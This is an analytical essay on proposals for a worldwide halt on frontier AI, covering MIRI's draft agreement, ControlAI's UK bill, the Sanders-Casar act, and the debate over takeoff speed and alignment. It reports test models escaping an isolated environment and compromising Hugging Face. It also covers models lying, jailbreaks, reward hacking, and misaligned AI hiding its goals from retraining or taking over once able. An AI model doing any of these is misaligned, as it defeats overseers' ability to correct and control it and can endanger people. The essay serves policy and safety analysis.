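# The strategic assumptions behind calls for a global halt on frontier AI

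## What a global halt means and who proposes it

A global halt on frontier AI is a proposed agreement among governments to stop development of the most capable AI systems worldwide until it can resume safely. No such agreement is in force. Researchers have published draft treaties since 2023, and in September 2026 legislators in London and Washington introduced bills that would outlaw the most extreme form of the technology at home and commit their governments to seek a ban abroad. People who want a halt base their case on strategic beliefs about how fast AI will move past human level, how much being ahead is worth, whether defenders can keep up with attackers, and whether controlling computer chips is enough to enforce a stop. Someone who fears AI can still reject a halt because they disagree with one of these beliefs.

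### The vocabulary

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier three years ago is ordinary now. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. "Compute" means both these chips and the number of operations they perform, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic). The draft treaties set their main threshold in FLOP.

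Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, or at all strategically relevant ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues define AGI as AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains, and they think it would probably come before superintelligence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has argued for many years that superintelligence could lead to human extinction.

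Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behavior the ones its developers intend. It is hard because programmers do not write a modern model's behavior line by line, as they would for ordinary software. Instead, an automated training process sets the model's weights, the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that produce its behavior. Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can go into the weights by hand and give the model a particular goal.

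Advocates of a halt worry most about loss of control, in which AI systems permanently deprive humanity of the power to steer its future. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under testing had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Campaigners reasonably cite the episode as a warning, but the escape was not a permanent loss of control.

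Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff would take months or a few years, and a slow one would take many years. People who expect a fast takeoff usually argue that once AI systems can do AI research, they will build better AI researchers, which will speed up the research further. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how far away automated AI research is, and cite independent forecasters whose median dates for it ranged from 2028 to 2033.

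In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Because of these estimates, they insist on a halt that covers the whole world.

The offense–defense balance describes how easy and effective attack is compared with defense at a given level of technology. An AI system that finds software flaws helps both the intruder who exploits them and the engineer who repairs them. Which one gains more depends on things like who has the system first and how long repairs take to reach everyone's machines.

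### Four different demands

People who talk about restraining AI may be asking for any of four things. The differences are clearest in a concrete case, such as a company about to train its next frontier model.

A halt bars a company from starting to train a new frontier model, and bars its competitors in every other country too, until the world has grounds to think that such work can resume safely. A conditional prohibition of superintelligence lets the company go ahead if its model falls short of superintelligence, and lifts the ban on superintelligence only if certain conditions are met. Pacing deliberately slows frontier development without prohibiting it, so the company trains its model later, or in smaller steps with more testing between them. Nonproliferation aims to keep dangerous capabilities, and the chips and methods behind them, from spreading to more actors, but doesn't restrict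 the company's own plans.

In practice, a halt and a prohibition of superintelligence overlap. Scher and colleagues want AI progress to stop before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, because they fear the resulting feedback loop would produce superintelligence before anyone could intervene. Anyone who shares that fear has to set the legal limit far below superintelligence. Someone who expects a slow takeoff can set it much higher, which leaves most frontier development unaffected.

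Nonproliferation differs from the rest because its supporters may want their own country to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues list racing ahead while slowing opponents as one alternative to their own plan, and they cite as examples 2024 essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also pairs nonproliferation with national competitiveness. These writers see keeping chips from rivals as a way to protect a lead. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, admit that their agreement would give up the American lead, which they count as one of its drawbacks. A politician's support for export controls on chips is therefore very weak evidence of whether they would accept a halt.

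### From a treaty draft to a draft agreement, 2023–2025

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti 2023) sets out a treaty text for governments to sign. Andrea Miotti, who then worked at the AI company Conjecture, remarked that few people had yet tried to draft anything concrete. He took principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the treaty, states would prohibit AI systems that take more than 10^24 FLOP to develop. They would regulate those that take between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, requiring security measures, risk assessments and outside audits. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however much compute they take.

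Miotti called the thresholds imperfect proxies. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, expecting to lower them. States would also rehearse emergency plans, such as stopping a training run just before or after it crosses a threshold. Enforcement is the least developed part of the treaty. Governments must report their large stocks of chips and negotiate in good faith to create an agency that would inspect them, so the hardest bargaining would come after they sign.

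In May 2025 Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, of MIRI's technical governance team, published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda that compared four courses the world might take: an American national project to build advanced AI first, light regulation of private companies, a standoff in which states deter one another by threatening sabotage, and a halt. Barnett and Scher preferred the halt, and wanted governments to start by building an "off switch", the technical and legal capacity to stop dangerous development on demand. The later MIRI draft draws on this agenda to argue that a halt would also help against mass unemployment, misuse and geopolitical instability, so people who doubt the danger of misaligned AI might still have reason to back one.

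In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, organized a public statement about a sentence long. The signatories call for a conditional prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, lists among the signatories Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Such a short text makes it easier to gather signatories this varied, because it contains no threshold, inspector or penalty for them to object to.

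MIRI's draft agreement followed in November 2025 and adds the detail that the statement lacks. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. Other countries would join over time, drawn by benefits and, where necessary, pressured by sanctions. The coalition would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, since otherwise the permitted compute would produce more capable models every year, and it would track and inspect AI chips to verify compliance. Scher and colleagues expect that the halt might have to last for decades, until researchers have solved the critical problems of alignment.

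The upper limit in Scher and colleagues' agreement is the one Miotti proposed two years earlier, but Miotti's treaty requires states to ban even the possession and use of systems above it. By 2025 that would have banned many products in ordinary use. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Their agreement prohibits only new training at that scale, so people could keep using the AI they already have. This makes the halt much easier to accept, but it also leaves in place whatever capabilities exist on the day of signing.

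Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks, including forgone benefits from AI, some added risk of authoritarian abuse, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and losses for industry and financial markets. They believe the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at once, but warn that further progress in AI could make it less so. They concede that the political will does not exist, and offer a version that governments could adopt in stages.

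### The bills of September 2026

The idea first reached the British Parliament as a question from the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath. He asked the government what plans it had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, according to Parallel Parliament's record for *Thursday 29th January 2026*. He thanked ControlAI, the campaigning nonprofit that Miotti now runs, for its support.

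A bill followed a little over seven months later. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists a motion headed "Artificial superintelligence" for 8 September under the ten-minute rule, which lets a backbench MP introduce a bill with a short speech. The motion was from Alex Sobel, MP for Leeds Central and Headingley. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, ControlAI drafted the bill.

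ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not refer to human intelligence, so a system that excels only at breaking into military networks might qualify, while one that excels only at mathematics would not.

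The draft makes it a crime to develop such a system intentionally or recklessly, with sentences up to life imprisonment, and fines for companies of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Good intentions are no defense. The clauses likely to affect developers first concern what ControlAI calls precursors. Ministers would have to monitor the supply of compute and prescribe precautions against material improvement in four AI skills: cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. The draft also bans automated AI research, with the same penalties as for superintelligence, wherever AI systems decide the aims or methods of the research without a person's prior approval at each stage. In this form, the measure would restrict much of frontier development, although its supporters describe it as a ban on superintelligence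 alone.

More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, but the government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Private members' bills rarely become law without government support. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave 13 November as the date for the second reading and described the bill as unlikely to get much further.

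The American counterpart is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas. Accounts of its date differ. MeriTalk reports that Sanders introduced it on 3 September, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) discussed bills in both countries on 8 September. But the Los Angeles Times published its report of the unveiling, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), on 23 September. The sponsors may have announced the bill some weeks before they released the text.

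The act combines two of the four demands. It would permanently ban superintelligence, and it would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty."

The scope of the permanent ban depends on how the bill defines superintelligence, and two accounts of the bill differ. *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors' announcement as reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, defines it as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. MeriTalk, working from a summary of the bill, gives a definition that also includes AI that matches human performance across a broad range of domains,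 or that could easily be modified to do so. Under that definition, the permanent ban would also cover AGI.

Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* puts the threshold for the pause at 10^25 training operations, ten times the limit in both draft treaties. An American company could therefore still train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1.

The sponsors of both bills know that neither would bring about a global halt by itself, since each binds only one country. The British draft lists progress toward an international agreement among its purposes. The American act would make it national policy to pursue such agreements and to use tools like export controls against superintelligence abroad. Export controls are the favorite tool of people who want to protect a lead, but the act would use them to support a ban.

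Some employees of AI companies endorsed the American bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he was not speaking for his employer. The Los Angeles Times considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The midterm elections of November 2026 improved its prospects. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona then called for a pause, regulation and a permanent ban. However, both versions of the bill were still in committee. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

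### Pacing, and the objection to it

The heads of the leading AI companies made a different demand, to pace frontier development. Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the speed of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Within days, Miotti noted that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI had joined the call for pacing. Amodei published a second part in November. *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, in IBTimes UK, summarizes it as principles for legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators, and measures to manage the pace of frontier development.

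Miotti replied that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". In his view, a superintelligence that nobody can control would be just as deadly if it arrived some years later, and only a worldwide prohibition would remove the danger.

Taken literally, Miotti's claim is too strong. Slowing down does reduce the risk if researchers use the extra months to learn something useful about alignment, or if governments use them to build the means to inspect and stop a training run. A halt is also a delay, and its advocates are counting on these same gains. But Miotti is right that there is a real difference. Under pacing, a developer can proceed slowly and carefully the whole way and still reach superintelligence without having to show anyone that it is safe, whereas a halt or a conditional prohibition forbids the last step until someone has shown this. Outside evaluators reduce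 this difference only if somebody can refuse permission after a bad report.

Pacing is in one respect the broader demand. Miotti wants AI for defense, science and economic competitiveness to continue, and he presents ControlAI's draft for Congress as an alternative to pacing all AI. It is doubtful that a law could separate the AI he wants to continue from the AI he wants to stop as cleanly as he suggests, because the precursor clauses of ControlAI's British draft would affect so much ordinary frontier work.

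Governments have so far not gone even as far as pacing. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He relied on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* that the institute was "highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. The institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. MIRI starts from a similar worry, but Burnham's remedy is much milder and would not oblige anyone to stop or slow down. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by 10 Downing Street, lists four guardrails that he wants the G20 countries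 to adopt in 2027 as a "Manchester Compact": human control over AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit.

President Donald Trump is even further from supporting a halt. He has made winning the AI race against China a national priority, and he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Every version of a halt depends on Washington and Beijing, but their dialogue on AI in November 2026 contains no commitment to slow down.

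## The argument for a halt, premise by premise

Advocates of a halt are asking for far more than any government has offered. Their argument has seven premises. MIRI's researchers make all seven claims, though not in this order:

1. Developers may build superintelligence within years or decades.
2. Whoever builds it with present methods will lose control of it.
3. The passage from human-level AI to superintelligence will be too fast for anyone to correct mistakes on the way.
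4. So being first makes nobody safe.
5. Defensive technology cannot contain the result.
6. Governments can stop development worldwide, because it needs scarce, specialized chips.
7. The stop is worth what it costs.

Premises 1 to 5 describe a danger. Premise 6 is that governments have a way to avert it, and premise 7 is that they should use it.

### Where MIRI expects disagreement

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) ends its research agenda with a list of assumptions that readers may reject. Barnett and Scher compiled the list from discussions with people involved in the debate, and they accept that their plans would change if these assumptions proved substantially wrong. The left column below uses their headings, where ASI means artificial superintelligence.

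| Point of disagreement | What the agenda assumes | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| AGI and ASI are possible and powerful | AI can eventually outdo people in every intellectual domain, with effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's | 1 |
| Timelines and takeoff | Catastrophically dangerous AI is years to decades away, and will go from human level to superhuman in under ten years | 1 and 3 |
| Alignment difficulty | Alignment is a hard technical problem, and failure could mean extinction | 2 |
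| No one wins a race to ASI | A Chinese superintelligence would be about as bad as an American one, since either would probably be misaligned | 4 |
| Defensive technology limitations | Defense will often fall short, especially against biological weapons | 5 |
| Feasibility of the Halt | Countries can agree on a long halt and can enforce it | 6 |
| Relative importance of the Halt | Other strategies carry major risks that are hard to reduce | 7 |
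| US government strategic awareness | Washington will come to treat advanced AI as a national security matter | None |
| Chinese strategic awareness | China will notice American progress and respond to it | None |
| Feasibility of a decisive strategic advantage | Advanced AI might let one country dominate all others, though not easily | None |
| Likelihood of conflict | The United States might try for such dominance, and China might threaten war | None |
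| Likelihood of the various scenarios | Events will somewhat resemble the four courses in the agenda | None |

The match is inexact in places. A nine-year takeoff would satisfy the agenda's assumption about speed, yet it might leave developers plenty of time to find and fix their mistakes. Barnett and Scher also expect too little time because developers are racing each other. Developers need to move slowly to notice and solve problems, and they won't if they fear being overtaken. On this view, humanity could fail even if alignment is easy, because developers rushed the work.

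The assumption about defense mostly concerns terrorists or hostile states with AI-enabled weapons. Premise 5 also has to cover a superintelligence acting on its own, which would be a very different opponent.

The scarcity of chips makes a halt more technically feasible, but does less to make it politically feasible. Inspectors may be able to find and count chips, but that doesn't give governments a reason to admit them. Barnett and Scher think the hardest part of preparing for a halt is winning over the key decision-makers.

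### How the premises support one another

Premise 4 follows from premise 2. If every developer who reaches superintelligence loses control of it, it hardly matters which country the developer comes from. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account of the agenda from April 2026, argues that even if the United States beat every rival and used its superintelligence to gain geopolitical power, its victory would not last, because "the advanced models themselves would immediately or eventually end up with the power." If premise 2 is false, premise 4 loses its main support, since the first country to reach superintelligence might then be very safe and other countries much less so.

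How much premises 3 and 5 add to the argument depends on what premise 2 means. If it means that developers will permanently lose control whatever they try, it already includes the failure of correction and defense, and premises 3 and 5 add little. If it means only that the AI will come out of training with the wrong goals, a catastrophe also requires that developers fail to fix the fault in time and that nobody manages to contain the AI afterwards.

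Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Suppose that superintelligence has a 95% chance of ending up with the wrong goals, that developers then fail to correct it one time in three, and that defenses fail one time in three after that. The chance of catastrophe is 0.95 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 10.6%, which is above the 10% threshold even though correction and defense usually work. If the chance of wrong goals is only 20% and the other numbers stay the same, the risk drops to about 2.2%. To bring it back to 10%, correction and defense would each have to fail about 71% of the time. So the less likely someone thinks misalignment is, the more pessimistic they have to be about correction and defense to want a halt on these grounds.

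MIRI's researchers argue at both levels of confidence. Barnett and Scher call loss of control the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. Scher and colleagues open with the thesis of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. But they base their appeal to governments on the 10% figure, which they attribute to many experts. They point out that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly.

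The lower figure is easier to accept, but it is the chance of extinction, not of an AI having the wrong goals. Anyone who arrives at it has already judged, perhaps without noticing, whether developers could correct a misaligned AI and whether defenders could contain it.

Doubts about premise 6 raise a different problem. If developers can evade enforcement, a halt would stop the careful ones but not the careless ones. That could be worse than no halt at all, particularly if the careful developers were about to build something useful for defense.

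Barnett and Scher propose building only an off switch for now, which requires much weaker versions of most of the premises. A government has to believe only that it might one day want to halt. But the plan depends heavily on somebody recognizing the danger in time, and MIRI concedes that there is no guarantee of a "warning shot", a smaller AI disaster that alerts everyone before a larger one. Scher and colleagues also argue against waiting because, once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control how people run it as well as what they train next, which takes much more invasive inspection.

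### Four courses and their ratings

Premise 7 compares a halt with the alternatives. A halt can have serious drawbacks and still be worth it if every alternative is worse. Barnett and Scher endorse none of the three alternatives they consider.

In the first alternative, a US national project, the American government takes growing control of domestic AI development and keeps chips, model weights and research secrets from rivals. It then tries to reach superintelligence before anyone else, possibly by automating AI research. Success would give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no other actor could effectively challenge it. It could then shut down competing AI projects and force other states into an American-led order.

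Light regulation, which the agenda calls "Light-Touch", is roughly the present arrangement. Company executives and boards direct development, and the government may help with security. Barnett and Scher doubt it can last, since governments will not leave companies alone once their products affect the military balance. They also expect foreign states to steal the most advanced models, because companies cannot secure them well enough without help.

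Under mutual sabotage, the great powers keep AI below a dangerous level by threatening to wreck each other's projects. Security must be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for a rival government to monitor a project and interfere with it. Each side must also be able to detect and stop a project before it can give the other side a winning advantage.

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
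|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Mutual sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Misuse here means catastrophic harm by malicious or careless people, and harmful lock-in means a bad state of affairs that becomes permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, based mainly on the general descriptions of the four courses, and "low" and "high" don't correspond to probabilities. The halt's ratings also appear to describe a halt that works. The difficulty of achieving one is listed separately among its drawbacks, so a reader who expects incomplete compliance has reason to rate it lower.

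In the table, a halt rates no better than light regulation on lock-in. MIRI's later writing is more favorable to a halt. Six months afterwards, Scher and colleagues argued that the default course carries far more risk of authoritarianism than their agreement would. The two positions could be consistent, since a three-step scale can hide a large difference, but the table alone gives no reason to prefer a halt as protection against dictatorship.

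Giving each course a single rating also hides how much the ranking depends on premises 1 and 2. If alignment is easy and superintelligence is several decades away, governments have time to write and test ordinary safety rules, engineers have time to build defenses, and a halt gives up a great deal for little benefit. If alignment is easy but superintelligence is only a few years away, a national project looks better than it does in the table, because one well-guarded project could keep dangerous tools from spreading before the world is ready for them, though it would still alarm every rival. If alignment is very hard and superintelligence is close, nobody wins the race, and a halt is clearly the best of the four courses.

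If alignment is very hard but superintelligence is distant, it is harder to judge whether a halt is the right policy. Decades of research under ordinary regulation might produce a safer way to build AI, and campaigners who pressed for a halt today could use up their political support long before it was needed. "Years or decades" in premise 1 therefore covers situations that call for quite different policies.

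All of these verdicts depend on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows. Underestimating the difficulty could be fatal, whereas overestimating it would mostly cause delay. This asymmetry favors a halt, as long as the halt holds. A failed attempt that gave the lead to a careless developer could also be fatal.

### The route that does not need loss of control

Even without the loss-of-control column, a halt does at least as well as every other course in each remaining column of the table. This is the second argument for a halt, and people can accept it even if they think developers will keep control of their systems.

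Scher and colleagues list dangers that arise even if AI remains an obedient tool. Rapid automation could destabilize economies. Malicious users could launch large cyberattacks or develop new biological weapons. New military capabilities could undermine nuclear deterrence and tempt a country to strike first. Governments could use AI for surveillance, propaganda and repression. Scher and colleagues also estimate that if a private company built a superintelligence that did what its makers wanted, perhaps one to ten people would control it. This last danger grows as premise 2 weakens, because an obedient AI is more useful to a would-be dictator.

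The risk of war depends on what governments expect of superintelligence, whether or not they are right. Of the seven ways Barnett and Scher think an American national project could fail, only one is misalignment. Another is war, and their examples include Russia threatening a nuclear attack if the United States tries to set off an intelligence explosion, a fast takeoff driven by automated AI research. Russia would only have to believe that the attempt might work to make that threat. The rows of the earlier table that matched no premise matter here. If China failed to notice what the United States was doing, or if no country could turn superintelligence into dominance, there would be less reason to go to war.

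By MIRI's own account, this route gives weaker support to a halt. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive these other catastrophes. They call a halt the only acceptable answer to misalignment, but only an effective tool against the rest. Milder measures might be enough for some of them, since the agenda also rates the risk of misuse as low under a national project and under mutual sabotage. The halt might also be shorter, because Scher and colleagues suppose that leaders would want at least years to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power, while alignment might take decades.

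If people can control superintelligence, a halt also sacrifices more, because it postpones a technology that could do enormous good under their direction. Premise 7 is then harder to defend, and the danger is less irreversible.

The two routes also have opposite implications for the value of a lead. On the first, the winner of the race gains nothing because the AI takes power, while on the second the winner may gain far too much. An advocate can use both arguments without contradiction by presenting them as a dilemma in which either nobody controls superintelligence or somebody does, and neither outcome is acceptable. The dilemma applies to everyone except people who think developers can keep control, trust the likely winner, and expect neither war nor disastrous misuse along the way.

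## Does crossing the threshold mean losing control?

Whether anyone would control a superintelligence depends on two claims that people often conflate: that nobody knows how to align one, and that takeoff will leave no time to learn how. Either could be true without the other. Alignment might be unsolved today, but ten years of work on nearly human-level systems might solve it. Or takeoff might last only a week and still go well if researchers had already found a reliable method.

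Barnett and Scher's claim that no one wins the race to superintelligence depends on nobody knowing how to control it, and doesn't require a fast takeoff. If takeoff lasted nine years and nobody found a reliable method of control in that time, every developer would lose control, whether American or Chinese, careful or careless. If a reliable method already existed, it would matter enormously who was first, even if takeoff lasted only a week, because an AI would do what the developer intended only if the developer had used the method.

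The speed of takeoff matters because it limits how long people have to learn what they don't yet know. Over nine years, a developer who looks hard for failures might learn things that a rushed rival would miss, and then who reached the threshold first would matter again. So anyone who expects a slow takeoff and still says that nobody can win has to believe that nine years of looking for failures would not be enough.

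### Why MIRI expects developers to fail

Scher and colleagues summarize the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It starts from the premise that people can see little of what happens inside a model. Researchers can sometimes find a feature in the weights that is associated with certain inputs or outputs, and activate it. But nobody can say with any certainty why a model made a particular choice, or how it would act in a situation unlike its training.

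Nobody can set a model's goals by hand, so developers train it to behave well, and it ends up with whatever goals that training produces. Those goals matter more as models become able to work on long tasks alone. Scher and colleagues point out that developers are failing at much easier problems. Users can still write "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to produce what its developer tried to block. Despite developers' best efforts, models also lie to users and cheat on tasks by exploiting loopholes, which researchers call reward hacking.

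Finally, Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only when AI is so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. A weak AI may behave well because it has the goals its developers wanted, or because misbehaving would get it nowhere. Developers have trouble distinguishing these cases by testing, since no test gives the AI a real chance of taking over. They find out which explanation was true once the AI is strong enough to have that chance. An AI with other goals might then kill people, either deliberately to stop them from building a rival AI or as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

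There is good evidence for the claims about opacity and goals, because they describe existing models. Jailbreaks are weaker evidence than they look, since a model that a user persuades to break the rules is in one sense too obedient. Most of the argument depends on the claim about timing, which is a prediction about systems nobody has built. If the worst failures showed up early, opaque models with faulty goals would be a serious engineering problem, but developers could work on it by trial and error.

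### The case for gradual, correctable progress

People who expect gradual progress have a good reply to the claim about timing. Each new model is usually a somewhat stronger version of one people have already used for months. Some models with bad goals will act on them before they are strong enough to succeed, and developers will catch them and learn from the attempts. By the time any model is dangerous, its developer will also have slightly weaker models that can help monitor it.

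Sudden leaps in test scores don't refute this. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, they usually happen when researchers notice that a new test has come within reach of current techniques and put all their effort into it. On this account, a steep rise in scores reflects a normal technological process and is weak evidence about general intelligence.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add reasons why progress might stay uneven. Even if AI speeds up research, it may still run short of chips for experiments, good data, or human judgment about which ideas are worth trying. They also think rapid progress is more likely at first in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as software, games and mathematics, than in messier ones. This is only partly reassuring about loss of control, because even if AI is slow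 to learn how to run organizations and win people over, it might learn early how to break into computers, which is software work.

The gradualist reply assumes that weak systems will fail in ways that resemble the failures of strong ones, and steady progress doesn't guarantee that. A bank can employ a clerk for twenty years without learning what he would do alone with an open vault. The gradualist can answer that thousands of AI systems will get thousands of smaller opportunities to misbehave, and that some will misjudge their chances and be caught. I think that's right, but catching a model doesn't fix it. Retraining might remove the bad goal or only teach the model to hide it, and with present methods developers would struggle to tell which had happened.

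### Three things people mean by "fast"

People who say takeoff will be fast may mean that it will be short, that it will involve a sudden jump, or that one project will pull away from all the others.

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI that accelerates research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Even at that speed, progress could be smooth throughout, with several companies level with one another.

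Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2. That one invention was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. An eight-year takeoff could include several sudden jumps of this size.

Cunningham and colleagues warn that if AI progress becomes self-reinforcing, a small gap in technical skill between developers could become a large gap in capabilities and power. The gap could widen quickly or over many years.

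A short takeoff leaves less time for corrections. After a jump in capability, what developers learned from the last model may not apply to the next one. If one project pulls away, nobody else has a comparable AI to check it with. Barnett and Scher's assumption is only about duration. They assume takeoff will last less than a decade and add that it could be much faster.

That range is wide enough to change the conclusion. Suppose developers need three months to find, diagnose and fix a fault. A six-month takeoff allows two corrections, and an eight-year takeoff allows 32. If there are ten serious faults, eight remain at the end of the six-month takeoff, while in the eight-year takeoff developers can fix all ten with five and a half years left.

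I made up the three-month figure, but it isn't unreasonable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out of an 11-week investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR, a research nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent those 11 weeks finding out how fast AI R&D was moving, without fixing anything. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three new internal models.

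The example makes the long takeoff look safer than it is. Those 32 corrections only help with failures that appear while people can still fix them. If the tenth fault stays hidden until the AI can resist correction, eight years may be no better than six months. Racing developers may also spend the extra time making their models more capable. On the other hand, AI might help with alignment research and shorten the three months each correction takes.

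### Where the threshold lies

"The threshold" can mean at least four different things:

- AI makes AI progress twice as fast as it used to be.
- AI progress can keep accelerating without more researchers or chips.
- AI can do all of AI research without people.
- AI could permanently overpower humanity if it tried.

Crossing any of the first three thresholds leaves people with less time, and perhaps less understanding of what they are building, but it does not mean losing control. Anthropic makes the milder claim that AI able to build its own successors "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems". Even at the fourth threshold, humanity loses control only if the AI's goals lead it to try to take control, as MIRI expects they would.

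The fourth threshold would be very hard to recognize in advance. The only direct test is to let an AI try to take over, and nobody should run it. Developers have to measure substitutes, such as how well a model breaks into computers or deceives its overseers, and guess how much of each would be enough for a takeover. Scher and colleagues say that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, and conclude that governments should set conservative limits. They seem right to me about prediction, but the same ignorance means that a conservative limit could be far below the level that is actually dangerous, and the world would then lose benefits it could have had safely.

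Developers can at least try to measure the speed of research, and 2026 provided a test of how well they do it.

### Recognizing a doubling

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capability improvements at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to something like faster growth in compute.

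This has proved hard to judge. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the section's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and METR said that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research greatly before it could do the research alone.

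Anthropic later published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The index rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, which is a reason for caution. Anthropic also reported no sustained doubling of its pace.

METR's November assessment is newer and points the other way. The Indian Express reports that since October 2025 scores for Anthropic's models have been rising at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the speedup, perhaps about 80%, in a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s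 an intelligence explosion?*

It is unclear whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. The estimate is just under two, and the interval extends well to either side. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

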